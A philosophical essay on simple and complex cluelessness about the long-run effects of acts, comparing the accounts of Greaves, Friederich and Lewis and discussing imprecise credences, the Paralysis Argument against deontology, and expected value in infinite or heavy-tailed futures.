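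This reply works for the chairs, since we have no idea which way an investigation of their remote effects would come out. It works less well for population. If not knowing the direction of the effects were enough, the effects of bednets would cancel too, and there would be no complex cluelessness. So Greaves can use the reply only where we have no reasons on either side, not where we have reasons we can't weigh. Someone who doubts that complex cluelessness exists could use it everywhere, but would then have to defend equal credence even when the arguments on each side are different in kind.

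### Friederich's account

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, also thinks that exactly equal probabilities are too strict a requirement. Five years later, someone who helped the old lady is more likely to have befriended her, met her children or fallen in love with her son. So the probabilities of some remote effects differ between helping and not helping, although the case still seems simple. Friederich proposes that cluelessness is simple when we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of either act would systematically tend to be substantially better.

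Greaves's footnote on foreseeability covers the example as stated. We have a clear overall reason to think the friendship more likely if we help, so it counts as foreseeable, and she never said that foreseeable effects cancel. But the footnote doesn't cover what the friendship leads to. If marrying the son makes an additional child more likely, we again have to ask whether a larger population is good. Friederich's word "substantially" doesn't settle this either, because an asymmetry worth three days of life is tiny by the standards of world history but substantial compared with help crossing a road.

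Friederich then explains why some cases are simple by distinguishing sensitive from insensitive causal links. A link is sensitive if small changes in the background conditions would break it, and insensitive if it would survive them. Pressing a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather, so that link is fairly insensitive. But if helping the old lady leads to the birth of a boy called Max, that link is sensitive, because it depends on countless other details of the day. According to Friederich, simple cluelessness typically involves sensitive links and complex cluelessness insensitive ones. In a complex case, a couple wondering whether children would make them happier can draw on familiar patterns, such as a greater sense of purpose and more worries about money, but cannot weigh them.

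Friederich allows for exceptions, in which cluelessness is simple even though the link between act and outcome is insensitive. In one, Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost and no reason to prefer either road. Which road she takes determines whether she catches the boat, and small changes elsewhere would not alter that. Friederich considers such cases rather artificial, because Alice must have no reasons for either road, not even conflicting ones.

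There are also exceptions in the other direction. Whether a driver's glance at a phone kills someone depends on tiny details of timing, but the glance clearly raises the risk. Friederich could answer that the link between glancing and a higher risk is insensitive, even though the link between a particular glance and a particular death is sensitive. But then the test is whether we know how the act changes the probabilities, which is Greaves's criterion.

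Friederich also says that calling the act of helping the old lady "the" cause of Max's existence is arbitrary, since countless other events were just as necessary, and that people can't be responsible for everything they cause in this way. This seems right about responsibility, but it doesn't explain why such effects drop out of expected value, because an act can make a difference without being the only cause. Sensitivity probably matters mostly because it usually leaves us with no information about which act to favour.

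### Lewis's account

Gregory Lewis, on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the line by asking whether further inquiry would change our credences. We know we will never discover which movements of our hands prevent hurricanes, so our uncertainty about them is resilient. Lewis calls this simple cluelessness. We have more fragile credences about whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future. Lewis would expect his best estimate to change if he thought about the question for an hour, a week or a decade, although he would still be very uncertain. He calls this complex cluelessness, and thinks we should study such questions more and spend less time refining estimates of how many children a charity saves.

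Alice's two roads show how Lewis's test differs from Friederich's and Greaves's accounts. Her evidence is perfectly symmetric, but a passer-by could tell her the way, so her credence of 1/2 is fragile. By Lewis's test, her cluelessness is therefore complex, at least while there is time to ask. If the boat is about to leave and nobody is around, she should just pick a road. The test therefore seems useful for deciding when to keep investigating, but not for deciding when effects cancel.

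The accounts also differ on questions that nobody can ever answer. If we could never work out the effects of population growth, Lewis would treat them with rough indifference, as he treats hurricanes. Greaves would still see this as complex cluelessness, since the different kinds of reasons on each side would remain. Lewis's position is easier to live with, but it requires inferring that the effects cancel because we can't find out what they are, and the arguments about overpopulation give us reason to doubt that inference.

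### What follows for giving

Greaves has responded by turning towards longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a main consideration in deciding what to do, or, in its strong version, the main one. Friederich reports that Greaves suggested in a 2020 lecture that we choose acts for their expected long-term effects from the start, and recommended work to reduce the risks of human extinction and permanent dystopia. If long-term effects determine whether bednets do good overall, it makes sense to look for acts whose long-term effects we have some reason to think are good.

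Friederich thinks that complex cluelessness about bednets is less serious than Greaves supposes, and he separates three versions of the worry. The first is that saving lives leads to ecological collapse. He answers that writers such as Paul Ehrlich predicted this in the 1960s, and that child mortality and extreme poverty have since fallen without catastrophes on the predicted scale. The second is about side effects where the charity works, which researchers can look for. The evaluator GiveWell examined whether the nets breed resistant mosquitoes, damage local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from other jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. The third is that a particular net might save a future warlord, which Friederich treats as simple cluelessness.

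These are good answers to the worries they address. But sixty years without collapse is little evidence of how population affects the next ten thousand years, and GiveWell's four questions do not cover those effects either.

Friederich also denies that turning to the long term avoids the problem. Research on solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight away from the Earth, might limit global warming, or it might persuade governments that they need not cut emissions. Reducing nuclear stockpiles might make a first strike more tempting. If careful developers race to build advanced AI before less careful rivals do, they might build it before anyone knows how to make it safe. He adds that we can study a bednet charity's record, whereas even a small trial of geoengineering could weaken the will to cut emissions.

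His examples show that such work can backfire, but he accepts that some of it may still be an excellent way to do good, particularly if the risk of extinction is unusually high now. MichaelA makes a related point in Greaves's favour, that because people chose bednets for their effect on malaria, it would be surprising if bednets were also among the best ways to improve the distant future. Work chosen for its long-term effects at least starts with a reason to expect good ones. This gives it some advantage over bednets, but is far from enough to resolve complex cluelessness.

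Others on the forum think that complex cluelessness affects most altruistic choices. In the comments on Pablo's post, Halstead asked why uncertainty about a malaria charity should tell us anything about a climate charity. Daniel replied that many acts slightly change the pace of technological growth, which affects the risk of extinction in ways we can't easily predict. Halstead accepted that such general features exist but maintained that much still depends on the particular case. Daniel sees no valid argument from consequences alone for giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. He makes exceptions for some efforts to avoid extinction and to gather resources for long-term goals, and in 2023 he still knew of no other kind of act he considered robustly positive.

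A more recent argument on the forum would undermine even these exceptions if it is right. We can imagine an act's possible consequences only in very rough outline, and the details we miss could contain weighty reasons on both sides. Since our evidence about those details points in several directions, the argument's defenders conclude that the total consequences don't support any act over any other. They reject the reply that effects we haven't thought of cancel out, because each new effect we discover should change what we expect of the rest. One critic answered that we should then correct our estimates in the direction the discoveries suggest, but the defenders say there is no single such direction. They seem to need to show this case by case, at least for avoiding extinction, because Daniel's exceptions depend on the reasons for some plans being clearly stronger than the reasons against.

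## When do symmetric effects stop being harmless?

Even if the evidence about distant effects is perfectly symmetric, the effects cancel in expectation only under certain assumptions about credence and value. One is that the agent has an exact credence in each possible pairing of acts with effects.

### When a credence is a range

Some philosophers think thin evidence rarely justifies an exact probability. They model an agent with imprecise credences by a set of probability functions, called the representor, which includes every function the evidence does not rule out. Greaves uses this model in *Cluelessness* to explain complex cluelessness, but it also raises a problem for her treatment of simple cases.

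Suppose that either helping the old lady leads to the better of two distant effects and walking on leads to the worse, or the reverse. The effects differ in value by 1,000, and helping has a foreseeable benefit of 1. If the agent's credence in the first pairing is x, the expected advantage of helping is 1 + 1,000(2x − 1). At x = 0.5 the advantage is 1, as Greaves says. But if the representor contains functions with every x from 0.4 to 0.6, the advantage ranges from −199 to +201. The representor as a whole is symmetric, because every function with x = 0.6 has a counterpart with x = 0.4, but most of its members are not. Helping has the higher expected value on all of them only if every x is above 0.4995.

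Greaves considers three rules for such cases. On the liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function, so the agent may either help or walk on. On the restrictive rule, an act is impermissible if an alternative does better on even one function, so the agent may do neither. On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort of complex cluelessness. But if a range is the right response to symmetric evidence, each rule gives the same verdict in the old lady's case as in the bednets case.

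Greaves's principle of indifference blocks this result by requiring every permissible credence function to assign equal credences, which excludes the lopsided functions from the representor. James Joyce argued in 2005 that symmetric evidence does not justify so strong a requirement. In his view, someone whose evidence is equally incomplete on both sides should have no precise credences, rather than equal ones. A range from 0.4 to 0.6 favours neither pairing, so it seems to reflect the symmetry as well as 0.5 does.

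Roger White's 2010 paper "Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence" contains a puzzle for this view. Suppose a friend knows which pairing is true. She writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, paints over the heads and tails markings, and tosses the coin. It lands with the first pairing showing. The agent now knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the first pairing is true, so she must have the same credence in both claims. The toss gave her no information about the pairings, so her credence in the first still ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Her credence in heads, which was exactly 0.5, must therefore spread to the same range. The same would have happened if the second pairing had shown. White finds it absurd that merely looking at a fair coin should have this effect, and concludes that her credence in the pairing should have been 0.5 all along.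 Joyce accepts the spread, because the agent has learned that heads is equivalent to a claim she knows very little about.

White's argument is awkward for Greaves to use because it doesn't involve mirror-image stories. If it works, it seems to rule out imprecise credences about overpopulation too, and with them her tentative account of complex cluelessness. Meacham also argues, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, that White's defence of indifference principles fails. So Greaves probably has to rely on the mirror-image stories, which give a reason for equal credences that the arguments about overpopulation do not.

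Another reply is to accept the range and change the decision rule. Suppose the better effect is worth 1,000 and the worse one 0. Then the expected value is between 401 and 601 for helping, and between 400 and 600 for walking on. Helping has the higher minimum and the higher maximum, so any rule that scores each act by a fixed weighted average of the two favours helping. This seems right, because if someone offers us £1,000 for correctly calling the toss of a coin of unknown bias, plus £1 for choosing heads, we should choose heads. Under these rules, the effects are harmless if the representor as a whole is symmetric.

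But these rules have odd results in other cases. Suppose the agent in White's puzzle scores acts by their minimum expected value, and someone offers her a bet that pays £11 on heads and costs £10 on tails. She values the bet at 50p before looking at the coin but at −£1.60 afterwards, so she might pay not to look.

### Choosing what to investigate

Jay's objection is that what is permissible may depend on which of two remote effects an agent happens to investigate. This objection would remain even if every credence were exact. The agent could investigate either effect but not both, so neither is strictly unforeseeable, but at least one will remain unforeseen. If "unforeseeable" means that she could not have found out, it is indeterminate which effect she should treat with indifference. If it means that she has not found out, what she may do depends on how she spent her time. According to Jay,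 a rule about what to investigate would not solve the problem, because the same problem arises when she decides how to apply the rule.

Forschler thinks Greaves clearly has the agent's actual evidence in mind, and that the resulting variation is innocuous. A numerical example supports him. Suppose act A has a foreseeable advantage of 1 over act B, and there are two remote effects. Investigating either effect is equally likely to show that it favours A by 5 or B by 5. If the agent investigates neither, she should choose A, for an expected gain of 1 over choosing B. If she investigates one, she will either find A ahead by 6 and choose A, or find B ahead by 4 and choose B. Her expected gain over always choosing B is then 3. The two investigations are equally worthwhile, so she can pick either.

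Suppose the first effect in fact favours A and the second favours B. If she investigated both, they would cancel out and A would be ahead by 1. If she investigates only the second, she chooses B, which she would have rejected had she investigated both. This is unlucky, but she followed the best plan available to her. Jay's complaint is stronger for someone who thinks moral permissibility should not depend on where people direct their attention. Even then, the symmetry calculation holds, because effects she has not investigated still contribute zero when she chooses.

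### When harms count for more than benefits

The calculation also assumes that an effect has the same value whichever act leads to it. Many non-consequentialists would reject this as a guide to what we should do, because they think our reasons against doing harm are stronger than our reasons against allowing equal harm or our reasons to provide equal benefits. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* explains that the asymmetry between harm and benefit lets non-consequentialists forbid killing one person to save three but permit killing one to save billions.

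MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these views, together with the long-run effects of everyday acts, absurdly imply that we should do as little as possible. They call this the Paralysis Argument. In their main illustration, someone can receive one dollar for shaking a box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. Shaking the box will save a life if the total is below average and kill someone otherwise. They think non-consequentialists should clearly refuse. But driving to the supermarket is similar, since it will eventually cause some fatal accidents and prevent others.

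Suppose that a death we cause counts as −2 and a death we allow as −1, while a life saved counts as +1, whether we save it or let someone else do so. MacAskill and Mogensen defend weighting the two kinds of benefit equally with an example in which we have a single vial of medicine. We can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. We should clearly let the five be saved, so providing a benefit ourselves cannot matter much more than allowing one.

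Suppose that driving to the supermarket and sitting still at home each lead to an expected 100 distant deaths and 100 distant rescues. Sitting still scores −100 + 100 = 0, while driving scores −200 + 100 = −100. If the groceries are worth 1, driving still scores 99 less than sitting still.

We can see what has gone wrong by returning to the derivation. Let the two possible effects be a death and a rescue, and let k be the weight of a death we cause. If driving leads to the death and staying home to the rescue, driving comes out worse by k + 1. If it is the other way round, driving comes out better by 2. With a credence of p in each pairing, the contribution to the difference is

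p(−k − 1) + p(2) = p(1 − k).

This is zero only when k = 1. For any larger k, each additional pair of symmetric effects makes the case against driving stronger.

Even a large foreseeable benefit may not be enough to justify an act. *Chaos and Constraints* (Nye 2014) gives an earlier version of the argument. Nye points out that if we may not kill one person to save five, we may not kill N people to save N + 1 either. Even a hermit tending a garden will have many distant effects, so Nye concludes that plausible constraints on harming would require us to waste away or kill ourselves. He takes this as a reason to doubt the constraints. With the weights above, the driver would have to save another 100 lives to offset the harm, and MacAskill and Mogensen note that saving lives itself has vast further effects.

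The same number of people die in expectation whether or not you drive, so Greaves is still right about which act is subjectively better. But she also concludes that simple cluelessness is no problem "for consequentialists or for anyone else", and the Paralysis Argument casts doubt on that.

### Why would sitting still be any better?

The person at home also affects who lives and dies. The argument requires that they merely allow these deaths, whereas the driver causes them. This is the natural view of inactivity, but it has exceptions. In one of Jonathan Bennett's examples, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate if you don't move, and you seem to kill them if you lie there.

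Bennett proposed that we make something happen when explaining it requires a fact about our behaviour that rules out most of the ways we could have moved. Staying still rules out nearly all of them. So if the future depends on our staying exactly still, we make that future happen too, and staying still has no advantage over driving.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole history can depend on stillness even though no single event in it does. They imagine that staying still leads to three events, while each alternative leads to only two of them. If the alternatives divide evenly among the three possible pairs, each event happens on two-thirds of the alternatives, so none depends specifically on stillness. However, this example fits poorly with their own view of conception. If milliseconds determine which child is born, a particular person in the distant future would probably not exist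 on most of the alternatives, so that person's fatal accident would probably not happen on most of them either.

Their other reply is stronger. Suppose Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room while electric dust settles, closing a circuit and setting off an explosion that kills Bill. Bennett's account implies that Henry makes this happen, but it seems more natural to say that he allows it. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are unsure what distinguishes Henry from the person in the earthquake. They add that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it probably requires something almost as unappealing, such as following every impulse and never planning.

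### Ways out of paralysis

Lenman would object that unforeseeable harms are not a moral concern. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no fixed probability can separate the risks we can ignore from those we can't, since a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may not be when a million are. Another objection is that we don't do harm when someone else's free choice comes between our act and the harm. But it seems wrong to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even one who would otherwise buy them elsewhere.

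Fiona Woollard's account of doing harm requires every link between act and harm to be of the right kind, and a long enough chain will probably contain one that isn't. MacAskill and Mogensen respond by imagining a magician's box with a button and millions of unknown mechanisms inside. If we press the button knowing that someone in the front row will die as a result, we clearly do harm, however obscure the chain.

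The non-identity problem arises from the idea that an act harms someone only if they would have been better off without it. On that view, an act cannot harm people who would not have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many non-consequentialists reject this account of harm, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by an act owed their existence to it.

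Friederich's view of responsibility suggests a further reply, that we are not responsible for effects that depend on countless other details. But whether the enchanted dice kill someone also depends on tiny details of how we shake the box, and shaking it still seems wrong.

A more promising reply is that, by symmetry, driving is no more likely to harm any particular person than to benefit them. Nobody is worse off in expectation and the driver is better off, so perhaps everyone could accept it. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree, citing Frances Kamm's example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. They think a community should not buy it even if it improved everyone's prospects. This seems less obvious than they suggest, because residents who want the best chance of survival would vote for it.

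One objection to the reply is that it would also permit us to roll the enchanted dice for a dollar if they were equally likely to kill or save any given person. Defenders of the reply could say that banning everyday activity would leave everyone far worse off, whereas we would lose almost nothing by banning the dice.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer a different way out, which is to act for the sake of the long-term future. The act then aims at a distant benefit, so its distant harms no longer outweigh a merely near-term one. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. But this permits only acts that serve the long-term future, so even shopping would have to serve it. They accept that this is extremely demanding, and note that consequentialism is demanding in the same way.

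This solution also relies on being able to tell which projects will help. If a harm counts twice as much as an equal benefit, a project that might help or backfire on the same scale must be more than two-thirds likely to help. Complex cluelessness makes that hard to establish, and Friederich's examples of long-term projects that could backfire are a serious difficulty.

### When effects never end

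A consequentialist can avoid paralysis by giving harms and benefits equal weight, but only if outcomes can be compared. In *Chaos, add infinitum*, Hayden Wilkinson argues that if the universe is infinite as well as chaotic, this condition isn't met and Greaves's solution fails.

Wilkinson explained the problem in a talk, using a choice between saving five people and saving one. The first option starts with a lead of four lives. Its later effects then add a random amount to the lead at each time, with an average of zero. After T periods the lead is

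L(T) = 4 + Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_T,

where each Z is the random change in one period. If history ends, the lead has a final value, and its expected value is 4. If history never ends, the total value of each outcome may be infinite or undefined, and the lead never settles.

Overtaking, one proposal for comparing infinite worlds, adds up the differences between two outcomes in order of time. One outcome is better if it eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. But a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, so neither outcome stays ahead and overtaking cannot rank them. We then have no values to average. The expected lead is still 4 at every date, but using that fact would require a new rule for ranking acts whose outcomes we cannot rank.

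Ignoring when value occurs makes matters worse. If we only count how many people have lives at each level of value, every outcome contains infinitely many people at every level, so all outcomes are equally good. A weaker form of impartiality requires only that we rank two pairs of outcomes the same way if they have the same pattern of numbers, whoever the people are. Wilkinson adapts an argument from Amanda Askell against it. Suppose World 1 is better than World 2. We improve some lives in World 1 to make World 4, and worsen some in World 2 to make World 3. With infinitely many people, we can choose these changes so that Worlds 3 and 4 have the same pattern as Worlds 1 and 2, so World 3 must be better than World 4. But World 4 is better than World 1, which is better than World 2, which is better than World 3, so the ranking is circular.

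Wilkinson's repair uses the area under the graph of the lead. An outcome that is far ahead most of the time has a large positive area, even if its lead keeps returning to zero. He says the area is bound to diverge to plus or minus infinity, with a 50 per cent chance of each. One outcome is then better, though we cannot know which, and we may be able to use expected values again.

But this guarantee does not hold for the simple random walk. Rearranging a finite number of early steps changes the area by only a finite amount, so it cannot affect whether the area diverges to plus infinity. By the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, the probability of this divergence is therefore either 0 or 1. For a walk that starts at zero, divergence to minus infinity is equally probable. They cannot both have probability 1, so both have probability 0. A head start of four lives makes no difference, because it adds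 4T to the area after T periods, while the random part typically grows like T^1.5. The area keeps swinging between large positive and large negative values, so the repair cannot rely on the area alone.

The repair also makes the ranking depend on when value occurs, which seems morally irrelevant. Wilkinson accepts this because the impartial alternatives give us no reason to save anyone. *Infinite aggregation* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a related conflict. A theory can imply that a world gets better when value increases in every region of space and time, or when it increases for every person, but not both. *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* examines another difficulty, which comes from physics. How remote an event is in time is relative, so there is no single order in which to add up value.

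Michelle Hutchinson, who responded to the talk, suggested acting as if the world were finite, since our choices clearly make a difference in a finite world. This is sensible, but it does not follow from expected value alone. If we give any credence to an infinite world whose outcomes we cannot compare, the average over all possible worlds is undefined.

### Symmetry without an expected value

Similar trouble can arise even when every possible outcome is finite. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, discusses the probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)), where v is the value of an outcome. This distribution is symmetric about zero but has no expected value, because extreme outcomes are so likely that the average depends on where we cut them off. The average is zero if we ignore outcomes beyond a million in either direction, but about 2.2 if we ignore gains above a million and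 losses beyond a thousand. It stays at about 2.2 if we widen both of those limits by the same factor.

Wilkinson thinks that in the long-term future, life might spread to isolated clusters that multiply and die out independently, and that the total value could be enormously good or enormously bad. Giving this model any credence above zero leaves the expected value of every act undefined.

Greaves's point that we need only the difference in value between two acts does not solve the problem. If saving a life only added a fixed benefit, the expected difference would be that benefit, but saving a life also changes the rest of the future. If we treat the two futures as independent draws from the distribution above, the difference between them follows a distribution of the same shape, twice as wide, so it has no expected value either.

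One solution is to give additional gains and losses less weight the more extreme they become, which means giving up risk neutrality. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend expected value theory. Several existing extensions cannot evaluate the distribution his model produces, but he argues that a stronger one can. On this approach, symmetry can still support saving a life, but only with a principle that goes beyond comparing expected values.
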